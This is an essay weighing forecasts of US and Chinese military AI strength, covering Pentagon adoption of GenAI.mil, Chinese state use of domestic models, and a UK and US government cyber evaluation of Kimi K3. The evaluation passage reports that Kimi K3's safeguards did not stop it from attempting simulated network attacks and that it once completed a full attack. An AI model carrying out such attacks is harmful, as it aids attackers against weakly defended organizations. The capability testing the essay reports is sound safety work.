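The commission's target of an AI-ready military by 2025 was a recommendation rather than a forecast. The commission used "AI-ready" to mean having the groundwork in place, such as shared digital infrastructure, trained staff and faster purchasing. The Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil service to staff three weeks before the end of 2025, and more than a million of them soon used it. That is progress on access, but the number of users does not measure how far the military has fitted AI into aircraft, sensors and command systems, which the commission wanted most.

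SCSP found documented Chinese state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, with government projects concentrated in 2025 and 2026, but only indirect ties between the state and the developers Moonshot and MiniMax. Like the procurement contracts from 2020, this evidence shows that Chinese officials are adopting AI, but not how well the systems work or whether Chinese forces are adopting them faster than American forces are.

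Hacking is one military skill that outsiders can test directly. In July 2026 British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 the same tasks as leading American models and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One task was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, based on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser, the strongest models gained full control of the target about 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

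The gap was much wider here than on general tests, where Kimi K3 was only a few points behind. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would have been less useful to an attacker. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot released its weights a few days later. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, so it could be dangerous to a small, badly defended organization even though it was well behind the American models.

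These results support the view that the United States still had an advantage in AI with military uses. They cannot show whether American forces had kept their overall technical advantage, which also depends on weapons, training and secret systems. The commission's military forecast runs to March 2031, and even then there may be no public way to judge it unless there is a war. The forecast applied only if the armed forces did not adopt AI faster. GenAI.mil suggests that they have begun to, at least in office work, so this forecast too may no longer apply.

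The 15 to 20 years in Chaillan's forecast end between 2036 and 2041. He later corrected the forecast to apply only "if we don't wake up NOW", but he never explained what waking up would involve. If the United States is ahead in 2041, he can still say that it woke up in time.
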